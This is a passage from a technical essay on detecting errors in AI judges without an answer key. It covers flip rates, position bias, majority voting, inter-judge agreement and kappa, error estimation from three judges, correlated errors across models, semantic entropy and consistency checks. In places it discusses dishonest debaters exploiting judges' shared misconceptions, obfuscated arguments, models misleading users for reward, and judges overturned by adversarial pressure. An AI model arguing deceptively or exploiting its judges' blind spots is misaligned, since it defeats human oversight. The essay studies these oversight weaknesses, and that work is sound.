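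A judge with no average preference for either position may still be affected by order. GPT-5.4-mini chose the first and second positions almost equally often on MT-Bench, yet 13.7% of its verdicts changed when Norman and colleagues swapped the answers. It may have favoured the first answer on some questions and the second on others, or its verdicts may vary between runs even when the order stays the same. Comparing the flip rate after a swap with the flip rate on plain repeats would help distinguish these explanations.

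*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compares rerunning a judge with swapping the order of the replies. It tests five recent models on 439 pairs of replies from public datasets, each with one reply marked as better. When the order stayed the same, the share of verdicts that flipped between runs ranged from 1.8% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 9.3% for Claude Haiku 5.5, with Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B in between. Swapping the order flipped at most 6 percentage points more verdicts than rerunning did, compared with 37 and 21 points for two judges from 2024.

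Position bias has therefore become much smaller in the best recent judges, but capability alone does not guarantee this. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges of different sizes and generations and found that stronger ones had less position bias but still had some. Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5, which almost never flipped in Ayyagari's reruns, showed a strong position bias in *BayesJudge* (2026) when it compared summaries of articles. Its verdict changed with the order on 908 pairs. On 794 of those, it chose whichever summary came second both times, and it chose the first both times on only one pair.

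Speaking order can also affect human judges of debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates where the researchers had not tried to bias the judge, the figures were 75% and 32%, so swapping the speaking order would change the verdict on at least 43% of questions. The direction of the effect varies between experiments. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports a significant advantage for the second speaker when AI models debate in turn.

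### Removing flips without removing errors

Flips prove that a judge is making mistakes. Setting the temperature to zero is the simplest way to remove the flips, but it makes the judge repeat one verdict without making that verdict any more likely to be right. If a judge is wrong 70% of the time on a question and then always gives its most common answer, the flips on that question disappear and its error rate there rises to 100%.

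Haldar and Hockenmaier tested this on SummaC, a benchmark in which the judge decides whether a summary is faithful to an article. They made three judge models deterministic by switching off random word choice. All flips disappeared, but accuracy fell slightly, from 59.1% to 58.4% for Llama 3.1, from 69.8% to 69.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 79.4% to 79.2% for Qwen 3. One possible reason is that these judges can reason before they answer, so taking the most likely word at every step doesn't always lead to the verdict they would reach most often.

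The decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested are a clearer example. These models return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. One of them, Tev1 4B, gave the same verdict on every repeat but disagreed with the dataset's label on 34% of the pairs. Exchanging the order changed 24% of its verdicts, even though the prompt told it to ignore order. Showing each decision model both orders and averaging its probabilities removes the position bias by design. This changed accuracy by somewhere between a loss of 0.2 points and a gain of 3.8 points, depending on the model. (Some of the disagreement may be the labels' fault, since a rejected reply can be as good as the preferred one.)

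Taking a majority vote over several runs is a better remedy because it reduces error on questions the judge usually gets right. With three independent runs, a 10% error rate falls to 2.8%, but a 90% error rate rises to 97.2%. In both cases, the flip rate falls from 18% between single runs to about 5% between majority votes.

Whether voting helps overall depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the judge is wrong 10% of the time on 80 questions and 90% of the time on another 20. Single runs have an error rate of 26%, and majority votes over three runs have an error rate of about 22%. As the number of votes grows, the flip rate approaches zero but the error rate approaches 20%, because the majority verdict settles on the wrong answer for the 20 hard questions.

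On SummaC, the majority vote of three runs was more accurate than a single run for all three models, by 2.3 points for Llama 3.1, 2.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.2 for Qwen 3. Even with voting, Qwen 3 was still wrong about a fifth of the time. Voting also can't fix a position bias unless the votes include both orders.

A judge's majority verdict can be stable and still wrong. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini 50 times on each of 29 pairs of answers and tested how many votes it takes to match the majority of all 50. A single run matched it 86.6% of the time, and 11 votes were enough to reach 95% on average. Yagubyan describes the mismatches as incorrect outcomes and estimates about 14 of them in a benchmark of 100 questions. But this counts a run as incorrect whenever it disagrees with the judge's own majority, even if the majority is wrong and the run is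 right.

Yagubyan also measured the effect of temperature, but defined flip rate as the share of runs whose verdict differs from the majority verdict. A question that splits nine to one has a flip rate of 10% by this definition and about 18% by the formula above. Lowering the temperature from the default to zero cut the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The order of the answers also varied at random across runs, so some of these flips may reflect position bias, which a lower temperature would not remove.

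### Flips when nobody is deceiving the judge

Many verdicts flip simply because the two answers are close in quality. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, and the judges gave the two sides average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. When asked to compare the answers, the judges often picked a different winner from one run to the next. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the gap in quality between two answers affects how often a judge contradicts itself and how often it disagrees with people. Shi and colleagues likewise found that position bias depended strongly on this gap.

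Other measurements fit this explanation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, only 12.5% of Ayyagari's Arena-Hard comparisons changed verdict in ten runs, but on those comparisons about 40% of pairs of runs disagreed. Ayyagari takes these to be mostly close calls, though an ambiguous request could have the same effect. Lukassen and colleagues tested the link more directly, with decision models that gave a probability for each verdict. In most of the tests, an irrelevant change to the prompt reversed 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, and only 3% of those above 0.9. But when the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone or added a fake citation to it, even confident verdicts often changed.

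For someone ranking chatbots, flips on close comparisons matter little, because either answer is acceptable. In debate, one answer is true and the other false even when the two cases look equally strong, so a flip means at least one verdict was wrong. The verdict may have flipped just because the debaters had little evidence to show and the judge had to guess.

Comparing reruns of the judge on a fixed transcript with reruns of the whole debate can help distinguish guesses from more worrying mistakes. If the verdict flips when the judge rereads the same transcript, the judge was probably unsure. If the judge gives one verdict on every reading of one debate and the opposite verdict on every reading of another debate on the same question, at least one of those debates has reliably led the judge to a false answer. The winner of that debate may have argued deceptively, or the opponent may have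 argued badly, and researchers can check the transcripts for evidence of either.

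## What does disagreement between judges show?

Having a judge reread a transcript may never expose a mistake caused by the judge's own habits, but a different judge might notice it. Each time two judges reach conflicting verdicts on the same debate, at least one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements sets a minimum for their combined errors, just as conflicting verdicts from a side swap do for a single judge.

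The counting is the same as for a side swap. If the two judges disagree on a share a of debates and are both wrong on a share b, their error rates, e₁ and e₂, add up to

e₁ + e₂ = a + 2b

The sum is therefore at least a, but the observer cannot see b. If the judges disagree on 20 of 100 debates and share no mistakes, they could each be wrong on 10, or one could be wrong on 20 and the other on none.

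In one experiment, Carro and colleagues put two AI judges in each group and gave one a correct starting belief and the other an incorrect one. Before the debate, the judges disagreed in 64% of groups, which implies an average error rate of at least 32%. The actual rate was 47%. After the debate, they disagreed in 66% of groups, which implies an error rate of at least 33%, and the actual rate was 34%. The debate had cut the share of groups in which both judges were wrong from about 15% to about 1%, but the disagreement rate did not reflect this improvement.

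### Agreement by chance

Judges can agree often without being accurate, especially when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose the debates are about whether a solution is correct, and 90% of the solutions are. Two judges who accept everything will agree every time and never catch a wrong solution. Two judges who each accept 90% of solutions at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and each will be wrong 18% of the time.

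Cohen's kappa is a common correction for this. It compares the observed agreement, p, with the agreement c that would arise if each judge kept its own rate of accepting but decided at random:

kappa = (p − c)/(1 − c)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the two random judges, p and c are both 0.82, so kappa is 0. Norman and colleagues used kappa as their main measure when comparing AI judges with human labels, because raw agreement depends on how common each label is.

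The result depends on how the auditor records the verdicts. Experimenters often shuffle which answer is labelled A, so each judge picks A about half the time. If the auditor compares those letters, chance agreement is only 50%, and kappa for the random judges rises to 0.64. Two careful judges who each erred independently 10% of the time would get the same score. The auditor can avoid this by recording whether each judge accepted the solution instead of which letter it chose.

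Kappa can also make good agreement look poor. Suppose two judges agree on 94 of 100 solutions and split the other six evenly. If they both accept 47 and both reject 47, kappa is 0.88. If they both accept 92 and both reject 2, it is 0.37. The disagreements prove six errors in either case. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, explains that when one category dominates, chance agreement is so close to observed agreement that a small change in either can shift kappa greatly, even below zero. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its main results, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa.

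Correcting for chance agreement does not remove the mistakes that judges share. If two judges both believe whichever debater sounds more confident, they will agree every time and their kappa will be 1.

### Estimating error rates from three judges

Adding a third judge lets you estimate all three judges' error rates without an answer key, if their errors are independent. Errors are independent if one judge being wrong about a debate makes the others no more or less likely to be wrong about it.

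The idea comes from medicine, where several doctors may record different things about the same patient. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patient's true response. The procedure starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority opinion, and estimates how often each observer departs from it. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to the observers who appear reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

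When there are only two possible answers, simple algebra is enough. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, started from the rate at which two classifiers agree. Let g₁₂ be the share of debates on which judges 1 and 2 agree. They agree when both are wrong or both are right, so if their errors are independent,

g₁₂ = e₁e₂ + (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

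(1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂) = 2g₁₂ − 1

Each factor on the left is 1 for a judge who is never wrong and 0 for one who tosses a coin. The other two pairs of judges give equations of the same form. Multiplying the two equations that contain e₁ and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves e₁ as the only unknown:

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2g₁₂ − 1)(2g₁₃ − 1)/(2g₂₃ − 1)

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of debates, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32/0.24, or 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so judge 1 is wrong 10% of the time. Putting this back into the other equations gives error rates of 20% for judge 2 and 30% for judge 3.

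The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the error rates 90%, 80% and 70%. Reversing every verdict leaves all the agreement rates unchanged, so the observer cannot rule this out from the verdicts and has to assume that the judges do better than chance.

These three judges split on 49% of debates, and each split contains at least one wrong verdict, so their average error rate is at least 16%. An observer who also knows that the judges err independently can calculate the exact average, 20%. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, developed a related method for larger groups of classifiers.

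The formula also fails if judges are more likely to err when a particular answer is true. Three judges who each accept 90% of solutions at random would agree 82% of the time, and the formula would estimate their error rates at 10% when they are 18%. Dawid and Skene's procedure allows each observer a separate error rate for each true answer, as does a model in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026). Their procedure still requires the judges to err independently once the true answer is fixed.

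### When judges make the same mistakes

Now suppose that 10% of debates contain an argument that fools all three judges, who behave as before on the other 90%. The agreement rates rise to 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8%, and the formula gives these results:

| Judge | Estimated error rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 19% |
| 2 | 17.1% | 28% |
| 3 | 26.0% | 37% |

Judge 1's true error rate has almost doubled, but the estimate has fallen slightly. This happens because the formula treats all agreement beyond chance as a sign of accuracy.

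*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) describes a possible warning sign. The true error rate on a finite set of debates is a ratio of whole numbers, so an estimate containing an irrational square root must be wrong. The estimates in the table fail this test, but so would those for nearly any real panel, because even when judges' errors have unrelated causes, the errors will overlap slightly more or less than the formula requires.

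Platanios and colleagues tested the independence assumption on classifiers that decided whether a phrase belonged to a category, such as whether "Monongahela" is a river. Each classifier used different evidence, such as the verbs or adjectives near the phrase. With three classifiers and the formula above, the estimated error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some fell outside the possible range. The researchers then dropped the assumption and searched for error rates that fitted the agreement rates with as little dependence as possible. With four classifiers, this reduced the average discrepancy to 0.5 points.

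This improvement would not help in the three-judge example. Independent errors at the estimated rates of 9.6%, 17.1% and 26.0% would reproduce every agreement rate exactly, including how often all three judges agree, so a search for the least dependence would return the same wrong estimates.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a more general limit. They study what AI models' yes-or-no answers about many items can reveal about the share that are truly "yes". If the models' errors can depend on one another in any way, that share could be anything from 0% to 100%, however many models answer. This is because the models might give the same pattern of answers whether the truth is yes or no, and no set of answers can rule that out. Assuming that "yes" answers are at least as common when the truth is yes as when it is no does not help, because they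 could still be equally common. Chen and colleagues conclude that the missing information has to come from outside, for example from testing the models on items with known answers.

### How often AI models err together

Several studies have used answer keys to test whether AI models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

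These percentages do not apply directly to debate judges, because a debate has only one wrong answer and two mistaken judges always choose the same one. They do suggest that many models choose some of the same wrong answers, and a dishonest debater would benefit from defending those.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more two models' mistakes overlap than their accuracy would predict. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. The overlap was larger among more capable models.

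They also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). Similarly, a debate judge that shares the debaters' misconceptions might accept a false answer that the honest debater also fails to question.

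Later studies measured how much information a panel of judges provides. Let r be the average correlation between the errors of each pair of judges, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. A panel of k judges is then worth about

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. However large the panel, this never exceeds 1/r.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Dawid and Skene's procedure chose the right answer 70.7% of the time, slightly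 less often than a plain majority vote (72.0%).

The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, and some items were contested, so a few of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike.

The strongest recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for AI judges. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. (This number describes how precisely the panel measures an average, not how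 accurate its majority vote is, which was 93.3%.)

A low correlation isn't always reassuring either. Hossain and colleagues altered another answer key so that the majority was wrong on up to 20% of items. They chose items where judges with a strong position bias had backed the side that lost under the new key. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the ten judges appeared equivalent to six independent ones instead of 3.4, even though their majority verdicts had become less accurate.

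*DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate accuracy from the consensus of AI judges. The judges assessed debating systems' replies against rules of good conversation, such as being truthful and relevant. They often agreed strongly, partly because some came from the same model family, but the estimates did not reliably match the official scores. The gap was largest for the rule on truthfulness.

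### Would a more varied panel help?

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different ones. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, and the most similar was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of only the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.9 independent judges, less than the full panel of nine. Family made more difference in *SynthAVE* (2026), where AI judges checked product descriptions for online shops. The correlations were 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, but the 21 judges were still worth only 2.6 independent ones.

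Mixing strong and weak models did more to reduce the correlation between judges' errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. The errors differ partly because weak models make many more of them. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's effective size from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three best models alone. On a second dataset, which covered safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

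Different types of model may still make the same mistakes as judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary chatbots with decision models, which give only probabilities. One decision model was confidently wrong on 84 items, and a panel of three chatbots gave the same wrong answer on 73 of them.

People seem to be a better source of independent judgements. Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the sentence tasks. The comparison favours them, though, because the answer key was the majority opinion of the same group, so a mistake most of them made would count as correct. In Carro and colleagues' mixed groups, people's accuracy also depended less on their starting beliefs. Those who began with a correct belief were 27 to 32 percentage points more accurate than those who began with an incorrect one, compared with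 62 to 66 points for the AI judges. This suggests that people and AI judges fail for partly different reasons, but it doesn't show how often they fail on the same debate.

Even very different judges will make correlated mistakes if they all read the same transcript. Suppose the honest debater misses the flaw in the opponent's case in 20% of debates. Each judge is wrong on 90% of those debates and 5% of the rest, and no judge's decision influences another's. Each judge's overall error rate is 22%, but any two agree on 88.8% of debates. With three such judges, the formula from Platanios and colleagues would estimate an error rate of only 6%. The correlation between the judges' errors is 0.67, so a panel of any size is worth less than 1.5 independent judges.

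One remedy is to give each judge a separate debate on the same question. If the honest debater misses flaws at random, the judges' errors become independent, their agreement falls to about 66%, and the formula gives the correct 22%. Comparing agreement on shared and separate transcripts would show how much of the agreement comes from the particular debate. Separate debates do not help when the honest debater misses the flaw every time, as can happen with an obfuscated argument.

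### Requirements that the judges cannot all meet

An observer can still use disagreement to test whether all the judges could be as accurate as required, without estimating their error rates. Two judges who are each right at least 95% of the time can disagree on at most 10% of debates. If they disagree on 12%, at least one of them is right less than 95% of the time, whether or not their errors are independent.

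*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turned this reasoning into a general test. The test goes through every possible number of correct answers of each kind and checks whether all the judges could meet the requirement. It raises an alarm if none of these possibilities would let them all meet it. It gives no false alarms as long as every question has a right answer.

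In his example, two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing A, B or a tie for each pair. One grader chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times, and the other chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. Suppose both graders had to be right on more than two thirds of the pairs in each category. Since one of them chose A only 4 times, A could be the right answer for at most 5 pairs. By the same reasoning, B could be right for at most 14 and a tie for at most 4. Those limits add up to only 23 pairs, so at least one grader must have missed the requirement.

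In a follow-up paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel reports that these counts rule out any requirement above 46%. This threshold is too low. If the correct verdict was A for 6 pairs, B for 15 and a tie for 4, both graders could have been right on at least two thirds of each category. The counts therefore rule out only requirements above two thirds.

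Judges can perform much worse than the test reveals. GPT-4, one of the graders, matched human experts' verdicts on only about 14% of the ties. Corrada-Emmanuel compares the test to a smoke alarm because it warns that something is wrong without identifying which judge is at fault. Judges who make identical mistakes never set it off.

The same logic applies to the people who write answer keys. The human experts who graded this set of chatbot answers agreed with one another about 80% of the time, so if each comparison has one right answer, they must have been wrong at least 10% of the time on average.

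## How well do these signals track error where the answers are known?

With an answer key, researchers can check whether inconsistency correlates with error. Inconsistency might show which of a system's answers are most likely to be wrong, so that people know what to check first. It might also show which of several systems is most accurate, or what the error rate is.

These claims need different evidence. To show that inconsistency identifies wrong answers, researchers have to compare one system's inconsistent answers with its consistent ones. To show that it ranks systems, they have to compare many systems on the same questions. To show that it gives the error rate, they need the inconsistency rate to match the error rate, and a reason to expect a match on questions without an answer key.

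Suppose two judges each answer the same 100 questions several times. The first is right in half of its reruns on 10 questions, always wrong on 30, and always right on the rest. The second is right in half of its reruns on 20 questions, always wrong on 5, and always right on the rest. Flips identify each judge's less reliable verdicts, because half the verdicts on questions that flip are wrong, compared with 33% of the first judge's stable verdicts and 6% of the second's. But the first judge flips on half as many questions as the second and still has a higher overall error rate, 35% compared with 15%.

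### Picking out the wrong answers

Most of the evidence comes from AI models that answer questions alone, without a debate. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked a model the same question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another model decides. In the simplest version of the method, P(c) is the share of answers in group c, and the semantic entropy is

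−Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Semantic entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.33 if nine agree and one differs, and 0.69 if they split evenly into two groups. When there are only two possible answers, as in a debate, semantic entropy and the flip rate always rank questions in the same order.

The researchers tested six open models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology and maths. They scored semantic entropy by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.79 on average, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70.

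The method works on errors that vary from one attempt to the next. For example, when asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a similar one. Farquhar and colleagues say the method does not address systematic errors, such as those that come from misconceptions learned in training, failures of reasoning, or a model misleading the user in pursuit of a reward. Debate training could produce errors of that last kind.

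Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much these exclusions matter. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further attempts all gave the same wrong answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 at separating other errors from right answers, but only 0.36–0.54 for self-consistent errors. The low scores follow almost by definition, because an answer that never varies has the lowest possible entropy. Less predictably, the probability a model assigned to its own answer was also a poor guide to self-consistent errors, scoring 0.46–0.63, compared with 0.65–0.86 for other errors.

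Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. As models in those families grew, repeated sampling therefore missed a larger share of the remaining errors. *Self-Attention as Transport*, a 2026 paper on detecting errors from a model's internals, still lists self-consistent errors as a limitation of such methods.

A second model can catch some of these errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a detector on a second model's internal activations as it read the first model's answers. Combining it with a detector for the first model raised scores on self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88, even when the test questions came from a different set. But training the detectors required answers already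 known to be right or wrong, and stronger models may share more of their errors.

A panel's majority verdict is also more likely to be wrong when its judges disagree. When all nine of Kohli's AI judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Their majority verdict was wrong on 28% of all items, so it must have been wrong on about 37% of the items that split the panel.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, examines which signals predict whether a judge will change its verdict when challenged. Nine leading models judged questions such as whether a comment was toxic or whether a person had written a text. The best predictor was the size of the majority among the nine judges before any challenge, with an average rank correlation of 0.59. The correlation was 0.42 for agreement between a judge's own reruns and 0.37 for keeping the same verdict when the order of two arguments changed. The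 panel's majority therefore predicted changes better than reruns of one judge did, although the study was predicting changed verdicts rather than errors.

The study also compares the changed verdicts with an answer key. Of the verdicts that changed after scripted challenges, such as a claim that three reviewers disagreed, 56–63% moved away from the right answer. When another model adapted its arguments to the conversation, the share rose to 70%. Pressure therefore reduced accuracy, but right verdicts were not necessarily easier to overturn than wrong ones, because the judges may have started with many more right verdicts.

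For example, suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 items, and pressure overturns 24 of its right verdicts and 16 of its wrong ones. Then 60% of the changes are for the worse, and accuracy falls to 72%. But pressure overturns 80% of the wrong verdicts and only 30% of the right ones, so an overturned verdict is more likely to have been wrong than one that held. An auditor could use this test to choose which verdicts to check, as long as the original verdicts were kept.

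### Contradictions in chess, forecasting and law

Researchers can also look for contradictions between answers to different questions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) checks a model's answers against rules that correct answers must obey, even when nobody knows the correct answers. If the model's answers break such a rule, at least one of them is wrong, just as at least one verdict is wrong when a judge endorses both sides of a debate.

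Chess engines play much better than people, so people can't easily check their evaluations. But if a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board cannot change who is winning. Researchers tested this on 200,000 positions with Leela Chess Zero, an engine that rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting the board changed the rating by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions, and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. The engine's rating should also stay about the same after it plays what it considers the best move. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after its recommended move, because the move let White force checkmate.

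To test forecasting, the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about events that had not happened yet. They checked whether the probabilities each model gave for an event and its negation added up to 100%, such as women holding or not holding over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035. GPT-3.5-turbo was off by more than 20 percentage points on 52.6% of these pairs, and GPT-4 on 10.9%. GPT-4's forecasts also differed by more than 20 points between wordings of the same question in 12.5% of cases. Repeating a question with identical wording accounted for less than a fifth of such large discrepancies, so reruns alone would have missed most of them.

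Researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then altered the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases, the model denied bail but would have granted it if the suspect's record had been worse. The researchers also tested a smaller model that predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. When they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions changed, but only 7% of its "violation" predictions did.

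These contradictions prove that the models made errors, but measuring how the number of contradictions relates to the number of errors would require an answer key. Fluri and colleagues also warn against trusting a model because it passes the checks.

### Ranking systems by accuracy

The same experiments offer some evidence that better systems contradict themselves less. GPT-4 had fewer large violations than GPT-3.5-turbo on every forecasting check. Leela plays better when it searches more positions, and letting it search eight times as many before giving a rating cut its failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But when Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish, a chess engine with a different design, they concluded that consistency does not necessarily correlate with standard measures of performance.

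Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) directly compared consistency with accuracy in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They tested forecasters built from eight language models on questions that had been resolved, but only after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

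They measured inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a trader can sell a $1 bet on each for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out no more than $1. In the researchers' version, prices move as the trader bets, which limits the profit. If the forecaster gives probability a to an event and b to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

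−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Forecasts of 50% and 60% yield a profit of 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for a violation. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also sum to ten points away from 100%, but they yield 0.057 because the measure weights contradictions more heavily when a forecast is close to certain.

When ten kinds of check were combined, this profit had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions based on news articles. A different measure of inconsistency, which allows for random variation in forecasts, had correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. These correlations may partly reflect better models being both more consistent and more accurate, but that probably doesn't explain them fully, since the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score.

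The best single check tested whether the chance of one event, multiplied by the chance of a second event given the first, equaled the chance of both. Violations of this rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 and 0.71.

The checks most like the debate signals tracked error less well. Comparing an event with its negation is closest to a side swap, because exactly one of the two can be true. Its correlation with the Brier score was 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters who contradicted themselves more were, if anything, more accurate. Asking the same question in different words is closest to a rerun, and its correlations were 0.57 on the website questions and 0.13 on the news questions. A forecaster can also pass both checks perfectly by always answering 50%.

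Paleka and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation between accuracy and consistency across rewordings on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. People often repeat these misconceptions, so a model may learn to give the same false answer however someone words the question.

More recent tests of judges do not settle how well these signals track error. In one of Ayyagari's experiments, on 80 difficult requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 2.9%, compared with 6–8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those figures alone don't show that Haiku is the more accurate judge. Qwen 3 8B did better than GPT-5.4 on repeats but worse on order swaps, so different signals can rank judges in opposite orders.

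### Estimating the error rate

The strongest claim is that the rate at which two models disagree can equal their error rate. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers twice on the same pictures, changing only a random element such as the starting settings. In one test, the two versions disagreed on 30.7% of new images, and each was wrong on about 33.7%. When they also trained on separate sets of pictures, they disagreed on 34.8% and were wrong on 33.6%. The match is surprising because two classifiers that are each wrong on a third of the images could disagree on anywhere from none of them to two thirds.

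The researchers proved that the flip rate, which is how often two runs disagree, equals the error rate on average if the runs are well calibrated as a group. Runs are calibrated in this sense if an answer given by a certain share of them is right that share of the time. For example, if 80% of a judge's runs favour answer A on each question in a set, two runs disagree on a question with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If A is right on 80% of these questions, 20% of runs are wrong on those and 80% are wrong on the rest, so the error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. If A is right on only half of them, the error rate is 50% but the flip rate is still 32%.

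Calibration requires that whenever every run gives the same verdict, that verdict is right. It therefore rules out consistent errors, which are the ones an auditor most needs to know about.

Even when the disagreement and error rates match overall, they can differ on individual items. Nakkiran and Bansal, who reported a similar effect in 2020, found many images with more disagreement than error and many others with more error than disagreement, and these differences happened to cancel out.

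Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Checking whether the runs are calibrated on new questions requires the right answers, and with those one can calculate the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when the new data resemble the training data.

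To test that assumption, Kirsch and Gal trained 25 image classifiers and measured their calibration at different levels of disagreement. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose, even on images like those in training, and it was worse overall on a set that included images from another source. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement may be useful in practice for such classifiers, even though the calibration argument cannot guarantee it.

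Jiang and colleagues found the match less reliable on unfamiliar data. It held roughly for many combinations of training and test images drawn from photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but failed for some, such as classifiers trained on photographs and tested on sketches. Debate faces a similar problem if auditors check the match on questions with known answers and then rely on it for harder questions whose answers are unknown.

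For two judges with the same error rate e, the size of the match depends on the correlation r between their errors. They disagree at the rate

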